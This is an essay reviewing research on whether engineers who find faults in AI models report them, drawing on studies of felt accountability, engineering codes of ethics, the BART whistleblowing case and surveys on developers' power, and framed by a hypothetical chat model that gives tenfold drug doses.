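The closest evidence on AI developers comes from open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. For *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*, Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 contributors to popular open-source AI projects. Sixteen contributed only in their free time, five worked on the projects full-time for companies such as Alphabet and Meta, and five also maintained a project.

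These developers have unusually little formal accountability. Of the 70 most popular open-source AI projects, 56 used one of two standard licences under which developers accept no liability for their code. Many of the developers paid little attention to licences, though, and felt accountable for other reasons. They felt more accountable when an employer paid them, when their reputation was at stake, or when many other projects depended on their code, with one saying that "every mistake I make would affect so many people".

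Developers who felt more accountable said they checked their code more carefully and were more willing to fix bugs that users reported. But feeling accountable also discouraged them from contributing. Volunteers saw accountability as an unpaid burden, and one maintainer said that if contributors had to answer for everything they released, "nobody would make open source work".

Bartsch and colleagues didn't inspect the code, so their evidence that quality improved is the developers' own account. The interviews were also about the developers' own code, which is closer to fault responsibility than to the position of a tester who finds somebody else's error. Still, they suggest a drawback that the student experiments couldn't detect, because students had to stay on the project they were given. A developer who dislikes the burden can leave the project and will then find no faults there to report.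 Employees have less freedom than volunteers, but an engineer could still ask for a transfer from medical testing to less worrying work.

Felt accountability may also affect how developers design AI. Bartsch and Schmidt (2023), in *How AI Developers' Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions*, surveyed 132 people using hypothetical scenarios. Developers who felt accountable tended to prefer systems that were less autonomous and easier to understand, but also more able to keep learning after release. Continued learning could introduce errors that didn't appear in testing, such as giving wrong doses.

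Messages from researchers can also make engineers feel more responsible. Schmidt, Bartsch and Adam, in *The Role of Process and Outcome Accountability Claims*, designed messages for coding software and tested them on 164 AI developers. Telling developers they were accountable for their process made them feel more accountable than telling them they were accountable for the outcome. The difference largely disappeared when the messages came with supporting evidence.

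None of these researchers measured whether developers reported a problem. Controlled experiments with AI practitioners are rare anyway, as Deng and colleagues' review found. Several basic questions therefore remain untested on the people who build AI models:

- whether those who feel more responsible report more of the problems they find
- whether making them feel more responsible leads to more reports
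- whether they are less likely to report a fault that they caused
- whether any such effect would survive a real launch date, with real jobs at risk

An experiment could answer at least the first three questions. Researchers could hire practitioners to test a model, show a randomly chosen half of them the kind of message that Schmidt, Bartsch and Adam designed, and hide a dose ten times the correct one among the model's answers. They could also tell some of the testers that the error came from data they had prepared. The researchers would then record who reported the dose, to whom, and how soon.

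### How much could more responsibility help?

Even if feeling responsible does make engineers more likely to report, how much it helps depends on the other steps between seeing a problem and reporting it. In an invented example, an engineer has an 80% chance of noticing the wrong doses, then a 60% chance of judging them serious, a 50% chance of feeling responsible, and a 50% chance of thinking a report is worthwhile, with each step depending on the one before. The chance of a report is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12%.

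| Situation | Notices | Judges it serious | Feels responsible | Thinks a report is worthwhile | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| The engineer feels more responsible | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22% |
| The same, but managers ignore or punish reports | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4% |
| The engineer caused the fault and fears blame | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9% |
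| Reporting faults is part of the engineer's job | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 35% |

In the starting case, raising felt responsibility from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the chance of a report, adding ten percentage points. Where engineers expect managers to ignore or punish them, a campaign that raised felt responsibility by the same amount would add only two points, taking the chance from about 2% to 4%.

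The row for an engineer who caused the fault shows how more responsibility could lead to fewer reports. This engineer feels as responsible as the one in the second row but has more to lose, so the chance of a report falls below the starting point. With these numbers, that happens whenever "worthwhile" is below about 0.28.

The last figure covers both what a report might achieve and how it might harm the person who makes it. *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), a paper on IT projects, explains people's intentions to report by the difference between the benefits and drawbacks of reporting.

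An engineer's official role can affect how much good reporting does. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which people tended to ignore bad news about a project when it came from someone whose role didn't include reporting it, or who didn't seem credible. An engineer assigned only to measure accuracy might be right to expect little from telling the release manager about the tenfold dose. If the company made reporting such faults part of the job, that would give the engineer more reason to feel responsible and the release manager more reason to listen.

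## When does an engineer have a duty to report, and do professional codes help?

A profession, like a company, can make reporting part of an engineer's job. Engineering societies have published codes of ethics for more than a century, and the main codes today require members to report dangers to the public even against their employer's wishes. An engineer who accepted such a code couldn't excuse staying silent about a tenfold dose by saying that nobody had assigned them to medical safety.

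### How the public came to outrank the employer

Early American codes put the employer first. The code that the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted in 1912 made protecting the interests of a client or employer an engineer's first professional obligation, while duties to the public were mostly about explaining engineering fairly (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*). But according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the code also dealt with disclosing factors that might endanger the public.

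Critics objected to these priorities almost immediately. By 1973 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had reversed them, and its code required an engineer to regard "his duty to the public welfare as paramount". In *Boycott of Public Agency Engineering Employment*, the society's ethics board confirmed that this duty outranks the others in the code. In another case, about poor plans and wasteful public spending, the board thought that limiting the code to threats to health or safety was too narrow.

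Three current codes could apply to people who work on AI models:

- Under the NSPE code, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate".
- Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) undertake "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".
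- Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing professionals must "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, though members should first assess the situation carefully.

The ACM duty would apply to the tester immediately, because three wrong doses in 200 answers clearly indicate a risk. The NSPE clause would apply only after a manager dismissed the tester's concerns.

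However, a code has little force against an employer. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that professional societies generally don't enforce their codes, and that an engineer who breaks one is unlikely to face more than other people's disapproval. NSPE's code is a partial exception, because US states license some engineers and could in principle act against those who violate it. But most engineers have no licence, and people who build AI models generally don't need one.

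AI engineers have no licence that they could lose for keeping quiet or use as leverage when they object. If a doctor refuses to do a task, the hospital can't give it to an unlicensed person, but an AI company can give a tester's work to anyone. Even a licence may not protect an engineer. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) describes the case of David Monts, a licensed electrical engineer who lost his job after exposing risks to public safety that resulted from upper management's orders.

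### Three engineers at BART

In 1972 three engineers at BART (Bay Area Rapid Transit), a new railway around San Francisco, did roughly what the codes required. Their case, like the drug-dose case, concerned whether an automatic system was ready for the public. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger reconstructed the events from more than 40 documents.

Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group developing BART's automatic train control. Beginning in April 1969, he wrote his superiors five memos about his doubts. In one report he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, received vague replies to his own memos and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in a different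 section, thought that supervision of the testing was unprofessional and the announced opening dates unrealistic. His managers didn't respond to his concerns either.

Late in 1971 the three went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix gave a report to the whole board and then told the press. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang felt this was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. In February 1972 the board heard both sides and backed management by a large majority. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix and told the three to resign or be fired. They refused, so BART fired them without giving written reasons, even though going to a board member was still internal reporting.

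On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened its first section, the train control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers. A state investigation and several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns.

The engineers' professional societies supported them, but with little effect. The California Society of Professional Engineers concluded that they had acted in the public interest, and considered going to court on their behalf but never did. According to the Japanese engineering society IEICE, the California society also accused the local chapter that had taken up their case of acting unethically, because under its code engineers were not supposed to criticise other engineers. It later withdrew the accusation. Anderson, who had helped to investigate the dismissals, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether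 engineering societies could protect members who follow their ethics, and answered "probably" not.

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE filed a brief supporting them. It asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. Such a ruling would have given engineers a legal defence that a code alone can't provide. But the three settled soon afterwards, so the court never decided the question. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. Unger gives the reported settlement as $75,000, while IEICE's account gives it as $75,000 each.

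In 1978 IEEE set up a committee that could support members who got into trouble for upholding IEEE's code. IEEE also backed Virginia Edgerton, who had tried to correct a problem with New York's emergency call system, and Salvador Castro, who had found a defect in an infant incubator. According to ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, the engineers in all three cases had lost their jobs before IEEE helped. IEEE stopped providing this support in 1998, according to the IEEE Spectrum article, whose author campaigns to restore it.

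### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

Many AI engineers have never joined a professional society. Philosophers disagree about why someone without a professional code might still have a duty to report.

Richard De George bases it on preventing harm. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers who want to go public about an unsafe product. They are morally permitted to do so if:

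1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns
3. they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board, without getting a satisfactory response.

They are obliged to do so only if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
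5. they have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George thinks the duty to prevent harm can outweigh an employee's loyalty to the firm. But people don't have to make huge sacrifices for a report that is unlikely to succeed. Other philosophers deny that employees owe a firm any loyalty, because they see the relationship as only an exchange of labour for money. If they are right, going public may not need a special justification, but telling a manager first could still be the quickest way to fix a model.

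Michael Davis, Luegenbiehl's co-author, bases the duty to report on the employee's own part in the wrong. He argues that employees must blow the whistle if they believe that their firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their work for it "will contribute" to the wrong unless they publicly reveal what they know. The belief must also be justified and true. The main purpose is to stop being complicit, so the duty holds even if the firm continues the wrongdoing.

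Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory, best known in De George's version, doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the Challenger space shuttle after it exploded. Boisjoly testified too late to save the crew, yet most people would call him a whistleblower. A defender of De George could reply that his testimony might still have helped to prevent another accident.

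Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, describes another account, by Ceva and Bocchiola, in which reporting is an ordinary duty of an organisation's members, because the organisation only functions if everyone does their job properly and someone points out when they haven't. Jing objects that this assumes the organisation is already open and works well. In a company like that, the tester would probably have little trouble reporting the wrong doses.

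### What the tester would have to do

De George and Davis mainly discuss going public. Neither gives the tester a reason to hide the wrong doses from the release manager, and De George makes telling superiors a condition for going further. They disagree mostly about what the tester should do if managers refuse to act. The table applies their accounts to four versions of the case.

| Situation | De George | Davis |
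|---|---|---|
| The tester hasn't told anyone yet | The tester may not go public | The tester has no duty to go public, because the company hasn't knowingly done anything wrong |
| The board knows about the doses and will release the model anyway. The tester has convincing evidence but doubts that publicity would stop the release | The tester may go public but doesn't have to | The tester must go public if the release is a serious wrong and the test results helped to justify it |
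| The same, but publicity would almost certainly stop the release | The tester must go public | The same answer as in the previous row |
| An engineer on an unrelated product has the same evidence, the board has refused to act, and publicity would almost certainly stop the release | The engineer must go public | The engineer has no duty to go public |

The tester could be complicit even though somebody else trained the model. If the release manager cites the tester's score of 98.5% as proof that the model is safe, and the tester knows that the results behind it include a tenfold dose, the tester's work is helping to mislead people.

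One objection to De George is that insiders rarely have the proof that his conditions for a duty require. The tester has only 200 answers and may not know whether another team has added a filter that blocks dangerous ones. Collecting more evidence could mean copying confidential files. The BART engineers couldn't convince their board, and the best evidence for their claims came from investigations that their warnings prompted. If they had waited for that evidence before speaking up, those investigations might never have happened.

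Strong evidence that going public will work is even harder to get. An engineer could nearly always escape the duty by doubting that it will work, just as an engineer can avoid telling a manager by saying "they'll release it anyway." Exhausting the internal channels also takes time. More than two years passed between Hjortsvang's first memo and the meeting with Helix, but the tester has nine days, and the board may not meet before the release.

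De George's account can withstand some of these objections, because an engineer without proof may still be permitted to speak. The stricter conditions only limit when engineers have to risk their careers. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that organisations often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, and that some go to prison, and asks whether these risks make whistleblowing more than duty requires. A more serious problem is that forbidding engineers to go public until the board has replied gives a company a reason to reply slowly.

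Davis's account gives bystanders too little responsibility. Suppose the only person who has opened the page with the three wrong doses is an engineer on an unrelated product. The engineer didn't contribute to the model, so by Davis's reasoning nobody who knows about the doses has a duty to report them. Davis could count the engineer's silence as a contribution, since an omission can help cause harm. But then everyone who knows about a harm and could stop it would have a duty to speak, which would make the account much more like De George's.

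The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davis's account covers only current insiders, so Jeffrey Wigand, famous for exposing the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, would not count as a whistleblower. Under that account, a tester could also resign the night before a model's release and owe the public nothing, even though the company was still using their results to sell the model.

The tester can tell the release manager without first settling this argument. An internal report usually carries much less risk than going public, and if the evidence is weak, the manager can order more tests. It would be unreasonable to require proof or complicity before an engineer has a duty to report internally.

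### Do codes change what engineers decide?

Even if engineers have good reasons to follow a code, reading it may not change what they do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

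Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version, and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most based on questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario concerned the responsibility to report. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during inspections.

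The ACM's code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded two students who seemed to have spent too little time on the code. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was still admirable for the ACM to maintain a code, but that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behaviour.

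The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one. In the scenario about reporting, 74% of participants who saw the code chose answer A, compared with 62% of those who didn't. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 26 percentage points. This gap doesn't establish that the code worked, because at least one gap of this size would probably appear by chance across 11 scenarios. The published counts also label the answers only A and B, so readers can't tell which one meant reporting.

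Participants in the control group had read that their company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a particular code with a general appeal to ethics. People given neither might decide differently. Like the student experiments on failing projects, this one measured only intentions.

Earlier research gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Cleek and Leonard, who had found that a code had no significant effect on business students. Several other studies outside computing found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Harrington studied computer misuse and found that codes had little effect on information systems employees, while denial of responsibility had a larger effect. This suggests that a code might do more good if it changed what engineers believed they were responsible for, instead of only stating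 the rules.

Real cases may influence engineers more than rules do. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 19 students recognised the Volkswagen emissions story, and none of them said they would write software to cheat the test. Students who didn't recognise it were more willing to. But the experiment didn't control who knew the story, and students who follow news about corporate scandals may already care more about ethics.

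### What future engineers think of codes

Many people entering the field have never read a professional code. Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026), in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, surveyed 98 master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in England between 2023 and 2025. Only 34% had ever read an engineering code of ethics, and 41% had never taken a course focused on ethics. But 55% often read news articles about ethical issues, so more of them may know about a scandal than about the professional rules involved.

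Sixty percent of respondents said they would definitely speak out about an ethical problem with a technology they were developing, and another 32% said they probably would. Most hadn't read a professional code, so their willingness must largely come from something else. The question didn't specify whom they would tell or what consequences they might face. One student admitted that "you never know until you are placed in the situations".

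The students trusted themselves more than other engineers. About 79% believed they would follow their profession's code, but only 48% thought practising engineers could realistically be expected to follow theirs at all times. Some of this gap may come from the wording, because "realistically" prompts people to think of obstacles. Students mentioned pressure from managers, the pursuit of profit, and rules that could conflict. They may also be overconfident about how they would behave under the same pressure.

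A code could be less useful to engineers who expect others to ignore it. Luegenbiehl and Davis see a code as a contract between professionals, who can serve an ideal better by cooperating than by acting alone. A tester who expected colleagues to support a report because the code required it would have less to fear from sending one. If about half of those colleagues seem likely to ignore the code, the tester may expect to report without support, as the BART engineers mostly did.

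The survey covers one university. Of the students invited, 61% took part, and those who cared about ethics may have been more likely to answer. The respondents' average age was 29 and some already worked in industry, so they weren't all newcomers.

### Can research norms take the place of a code?

AI developers may accept responsibility without having anyone to hold them to it. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the professional identity of AI developers, draws on earlier studies to argue that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong community that could examine their choices. The scientific community may partly fill this gap for some AI researchers, because its members expect each other to publish their findings, including those that make a system look bad, and to let outsiders check them.

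These norms have an advantage over the ACM code because researchers follow them as part of their normal work and can build a reputation by doing so. A researcher who shows a troubling result to an outside evaluator may not feel like a whistleblower. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. Korbak said that talking to the evaluator METR was the job.

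But a researcher can accept a duty of scientific openness without accepting a duty to protect the public, as many in the German focus groups did. A researcher could fulfill the duty of openness by publishing a conference paper on a model's medical errors six months after its release, too late to help patients who used the model in its first week.

Research norms also give staff no more power over their employer than a code does. The company can decide what they may publish and which evaluators they may talk to, and many people who test products never publish anything. The tester can still record the 200 prompts, the exact answers and the model version, as a researcher would, so that somebody else can repeat the test. That record would make it harder for a manager to dismiss the tenfold dose as a fluke, and it would begin to provide the documented evidence that De George requires.

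## What stops engineers who do feel responsible?

An engineer can feel responsible for reporting a problem, report it, and then find that nobody with authority wants to fix it. A colleague who sees this happen may worry about losing their income and keep quiet next time. Some researchers argue that a lack of power holds engineers back more than a lack of conscience. If so, persuading engineers to feel more responsible will achieve little unless they can also object without risking their jobs.

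Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) make this argument most fully in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 software practitioners between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked respondents whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, but did not define "ethical". The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Respondents had 17 years of coding experience on average. The researchers didn't set out to recruit AI developers, but most of the interviewees built "smart" machines of some kind.

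### One engineer and two errors

One interviewee had raised two problems in different jobs, with opposite results. The first was an error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several cranes had been in widely reported accidents, and everyone was anxious for the simulations to be right. When the engineer reported the error, the company did a big investigation and found that someone had entered data incorrectly.

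In the other job, he had to write a feature that rounded down properties' GPS coordinates when checking whether they qualified for insurance. Rounding a latitude down to two decimal places can shift a house's recorded position by up to about 1.1 kilometres, which could put it on the wrong side of a flood zone's boundary. He had lost belongings in a flood and knew what it would mean to be refused cover. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so somebody would check them. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. His manager told him off for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

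The same engineer reported both the crane error and the insurance error, but only the crane error was fixed, so a difference in conscience can't explain the two outcomes. The crane company had its own reasons to want the error fixed. The insurance client saw no problem, and the engineer didn't have the power to get that error fixed himself.

It may have affected later reports, though. He became cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so he could leave more easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical. An engineer who is less involved in a project probably notices fewer of its faults.

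### From a bug to the company's purpose

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns into four scopes, according to how much of the organisation's plans they called into question.

| Scope | Example | What would resolve the concern |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a crane simulation | Correcting the error |
| A feature | A boss wants an app to show where workers are at all times, though most have it on their personal phones | Changing or dropping the feature |
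| A product | A model that finds customers likely to take on more debt than they can afford | Cancelling the product or changing it drastically |
| The organisation's purpose | A company that makes payday loans | Closing the business or changing what it does |

The larger the scope of a concern, the harder it was for practitioners to get it resolved. The employee at the payday lender objected to the loans, not to his own work on preventing fraud. He saw no point in telling the founders, because they would have had to shut down the company to satisfy him.

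The three wrong drug doses are a bug under this scheme. The company presumably wants its chat model to give correct doses, so the tester has a better chance than most of these practitioners of finding a manager who agrees. That could change if fixing the model meant missing the release date. An engineer who objects to the whole product can expect much more resistance.

### What the practitioners did

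Some engineers proposed technical fixes, but these still needed a manager's approval. The engineer with the location-tracking app suggested switching off tracking whenever a worker left the site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the change was too much work and refused to approve it.

Others recast their concern as a problem the organisation already cared about. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying people from their faces would lead to bias and surveillance. He told managers that the team was too understaffed to build it and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two photos show the same person. This worked, but his argument would no longer apply once the company hired more staff.

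Some practitioners secretly refused to do the work. One, whose task was to get emails past spam filters, deliberately built a poor version. Another pretended to finish a task. This kind of resistance doesn't alert anyone to the problem. A tester who did the same with the drug-dose prompts, by working slowly or marking them as incomplete, would leave the release manager no better informed.

Refusing openly could work. One practitioner thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, and told a manager to write him up or fire him because he wouldn't do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others asked for a different project, which was easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other work. One company let anyone opt out of projects with military uses.

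People usually resigned only after other attempts had failed. Several learned that the company had hired someone else. One contractor who had refused a job later thought it would have been more ethical to take it and do it badly. But the engineer with the tracking app heard that his client cancelled the project after he left. A consultant who left the consumer-debt project had been the only person on it with serious software skills, and doubted that the others could have put the model into use. So "someone else will do it" was true for some of these people but not others, and they often couldn't have known which in advance.

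Many practitioners avoided the problem earlier by turning down job offers or never applying. One who wanted to stop working on weapons thought he might have to move to another state. The law played little part, though one man asked a prospective client for all the documents about a system he expected to break the rules, intending to take them to the FBI. He didn't go through with it. Only one interviewee had tried to organise a union, and he was doing it alone.

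### Money, visas and clients

When asked what had made it harder to act, one survey respondent answered "Money." Others mentioned a family to support, high prices, or needing the job to survive. People who had found it easier to act mentioned savings, few debts, or having nobody else to support. One interviewee had received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the pay.

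Visas can make the same problem worse. An interviewee told Widder and colleagues that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas must find a new job very quickly after losing one or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. If a tester on such a visa loses their job for annoying the release manager shortly before a launch, their whole family might have to move. The researchers didn't count how many respondents held visas or compare their behaviour with that of citizens, so this evidence shows how visas can discourage reporting but not how much reporting they prevent.

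Some practitioners feared that raising concerns would hurt their careers beyond their current employer. An engineer in humanitarian aid raised a concern about how a job-matching application vetted employers. A director replied that he couldn't fire the engineer, who was under contract, but that the aid sector was small and the engineer's career in it was pretty much over. Contractors and consultants also had to keep clients happy to win the next contract, so they may need to report a problem to the same person who decides whether they get more work.

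Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but friendly ones sometimes did too. One respondent found it harder to object because the boss was "a friendly chap", and another because the owners had tried to bond with staff. An interviewee who worked remotely said he found it easier to escalate a concern because distance made him care less about his manager's opinion. Yet the engineer from the insurance story had felt safest raising concerns with a client he knew and trusted. A good relationship makes punishment less likely, but it also gives people someone they don't want to disappoint.

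The process could make people ill. The same engineer was so distressed by what an employer wanted from him that he threw up in the parking lot before work. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after trying and failing to escalate a concern. Some felt like outcasts, though one felt better after finding colleagues who shared the concern. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among AI practitioners who repeatedly raise concerns about fairness.

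These practitioners plainly felt responsible, but Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, partly through channels devoted to software ethics. Engineers who had never worried about their work had no reason to answer, so the results can't show how common such concerns are, or whether engineers are held back more often by a lack of power than by a lack of concern. The respondents were also describing their own past conduct, which they may have remembered as better than it was.

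### Would most developers go along?

In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties, and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

The survey then asked what they would do if they felt pressure at work to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that someone could use to surveil citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

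It would be easy to conclude that three quarters of developers would stay silent, but the figures don't show that:

- The question was hypothetical, so the true share who would resist might be below 26%.
- The 26% combines refusing with escalating. A developer who refuses may tell nobody why, while one who escalates has reported the problem. The survey can't show how many would do each.
- Some of the 74% might object before building the feature. Just over half of developers at social media and advertising companies said they would do it "without significant objection", and this was a higher rate than in other sectors. If fewer than half of the others gave that answer, a good number of the 74% must have expected to object.
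- The example is ambiguous, since a security feature could protect people as well as help to spy on them. A wrong drug dose has no such benefit.
- The sample covered software developers in general and wasn't random.

Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty, or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway. Job pressure supports the argument that engineers lack power, but the belief that someone else would do the work is one of the excuses engineers use to feel less responsible. The survey didn't measure how much each reason contributed. However, 81% of the developers surveyed said their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced the company's products a great deal or a fair amount, which shows that developers see power as concentrated at the top.

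### Who raises concerns?

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about their real experience, recruiting them in August 2024 and January 2025 through a website that pays research participants. Of these, 123 (57%) said their employer's software had ethical issues, and those people answered further questions about what they had done.

About a quarter of them (30 of 121) said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue. Fewer (23 of 122) said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues, so at least a few people told someone senior about problems they had little ability to fix themselves. And 31 of 116 said their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

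People who spoke to senior colleagues more often also reported more often that it had made a difference, with a correlation of 0.59. Olson and colleagues think this may reflect a vicious circle in which employees stop raising concerns when doing so changes nothing. But people who speak up more may have more chances to succeed, or well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak and listen to them.

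Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and to feel that the company valued their opinions on ethical issues. Black practitioners were also more likely than white ones to feel valued. These results are surprising if power determines who speaks, because both groups are underrepresented in the software industry and might expect to have less influence. However, the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, so the effects of gender, race and country are almost impossible to separate.

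The researchers suspect that South Africa, home to many of the participants, explains much of the difference. They mention Ubuntu, a philosophy that emphasises communal responsibility, and South African corporate governance rules, which give weight to employees and communities as well as shareholders. Ubuntu would affect how responsible people feel, and the governance rules would affect how much power they have.

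### How much power do AI developers have?

AI developers may be better placed to object than most employees. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites Haydn Belfield's argument that a shared culture and high demand for scarce AI talent have helped activism succeed. In 2018, for example, Google employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project.

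Widder and colleagues object that this describes the most privileged part of the AI community. None of their interviewees who worked on AI considered themselves organised, and only one worked for a Big Tech company at the time. The protest at Google also concerned a contract that thousands of people could read about in the news, whereas a tester who has seen a model give three wrong answers would first have to persuade colleagues that there was something to protest about.

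Bargaining power also depends on the job market. The engineer from the insurance story said in 2022 that every developer he knew had found work within a week or two of losing a job, even after the 2008 financial crash. He thought this gave developers a duty to be difficult about ethics. People entering the profession since then are less confident. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. One said they would take an internship from Satan to avoid being homeless. On average, participants ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six named considerations.

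Desperation explains only part of this. Canadians more often said they needed any job they could get, while Americans more often said pay or career prospects mattered more to them than ethics. A graduate who could work elsewhere but prefers the higher salary has some power and chooses not to use it. Among those who had a concern and had applied to a company connected with it, only 55% said learning about the company's conduct made them less likely to apply.

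The students may also have felt more alone than they were. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, only 1% thought that their field as a whole was strongly concerned. The others might have been right about the field, since it can be mildly concerned overall even if a fifth of its members care strongly. But a new engineer who assumes that no colleague cares will expect little support and may never ask for it.

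Senior people don't necessarily feel powerful. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. The product managers saw themselves more as guardrails, who uphold standards set by senior leaders, though engineers often see them as gatekeepers, who decide what a company releases. One product manager assumed that other teams had already approved a tool as responsible. Another said that promotions depended on releasing products, so someone who stopped a release could miss out on a promotion.

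The survey also suggests that some responsible actions need much less power than others. Clear company incentives were associated with whether people audited AI tools or tested them for bias, but not significantly with whether they protected private data or documented how a model worked. An engineer can tell the release manager about three wrong doses by email, but needs authority to delay the release. So a lack of authority better explains why known faults reach the public than why nobody mentions them, though fear of dismissal could explain both.

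In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) review research on AI developers' ability and willingness to influence the technology, and conclude that the evidence is limited and often contradictory. They also find that developers' values differ significantly from the public's. Giving developers more power might therefore lead to more reports of the problems developers care about, while other problems that worry the public go unreported.

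### Power or conscience?

If engineers stay silent mainly because they lack power, those with savings or a sympathetic manager should report more problems than equally conscientious colleagues without them, and those who stay silent should be unhappy about it. If the main reason is that they don't feel responsible, the silent ones should be fairly comfortable, and many should stay silent even when speaking up is safe. The table compares these predictions with evidence from this section and earlier ones.

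| Observation | Which explanation fits better? |
|---|---|
| One engineer reported two errors and got opposite results | Power, because his conscience was the same both times |
| Practitioners found it easier to act if they had savings or nobody else to support | Power |
| Practitioners became anxious or depressed after failing to get a concern resolved | Power, because people who felt no responsibility would have had less to be upset about |
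| Data scientists with a helpful governance team said their project raised no concerns | Felt responsibility, because nobody was stopping them from raising any |
| Employees were less willing to raise an issue when more colleagues knew about it, even allowing for how safe and useful speaking up seemed | Felt responsibility |
| Most Bay Area developers said they would build a feature that restricts freedoms | Either |

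Neither explanation accounts for everything, partly because the researchers looked at different people. Widder and colleagues studied practitioners who already had a concern and found obstacles to resolving it. The researchers who observed the data scientists found people who had never had a concern in the first place. Both kinds of engineer could easily work on the same team.

The two explanations also overlap, because people with less power can feel less responsible. *Promoting felt responsibility for constructive change and proactive behavior* (Fuller, Marler and Hester, 2006) found that employees with higher positions and better access to resources felt more responsible for improving their workplace, and that employees who felt more responsible spoke up more. Companies may also promote people who already take responsibility, which could explain part of the link between position and felt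 responsibility.

Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied powerlessness in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of health-care workers. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that employees who felt they had little power compared with others at work were more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to hearing those concerns. This suggests that a tester without any authority could still be willing to report the wrong doses to a team lead who seems open to hearing about them.

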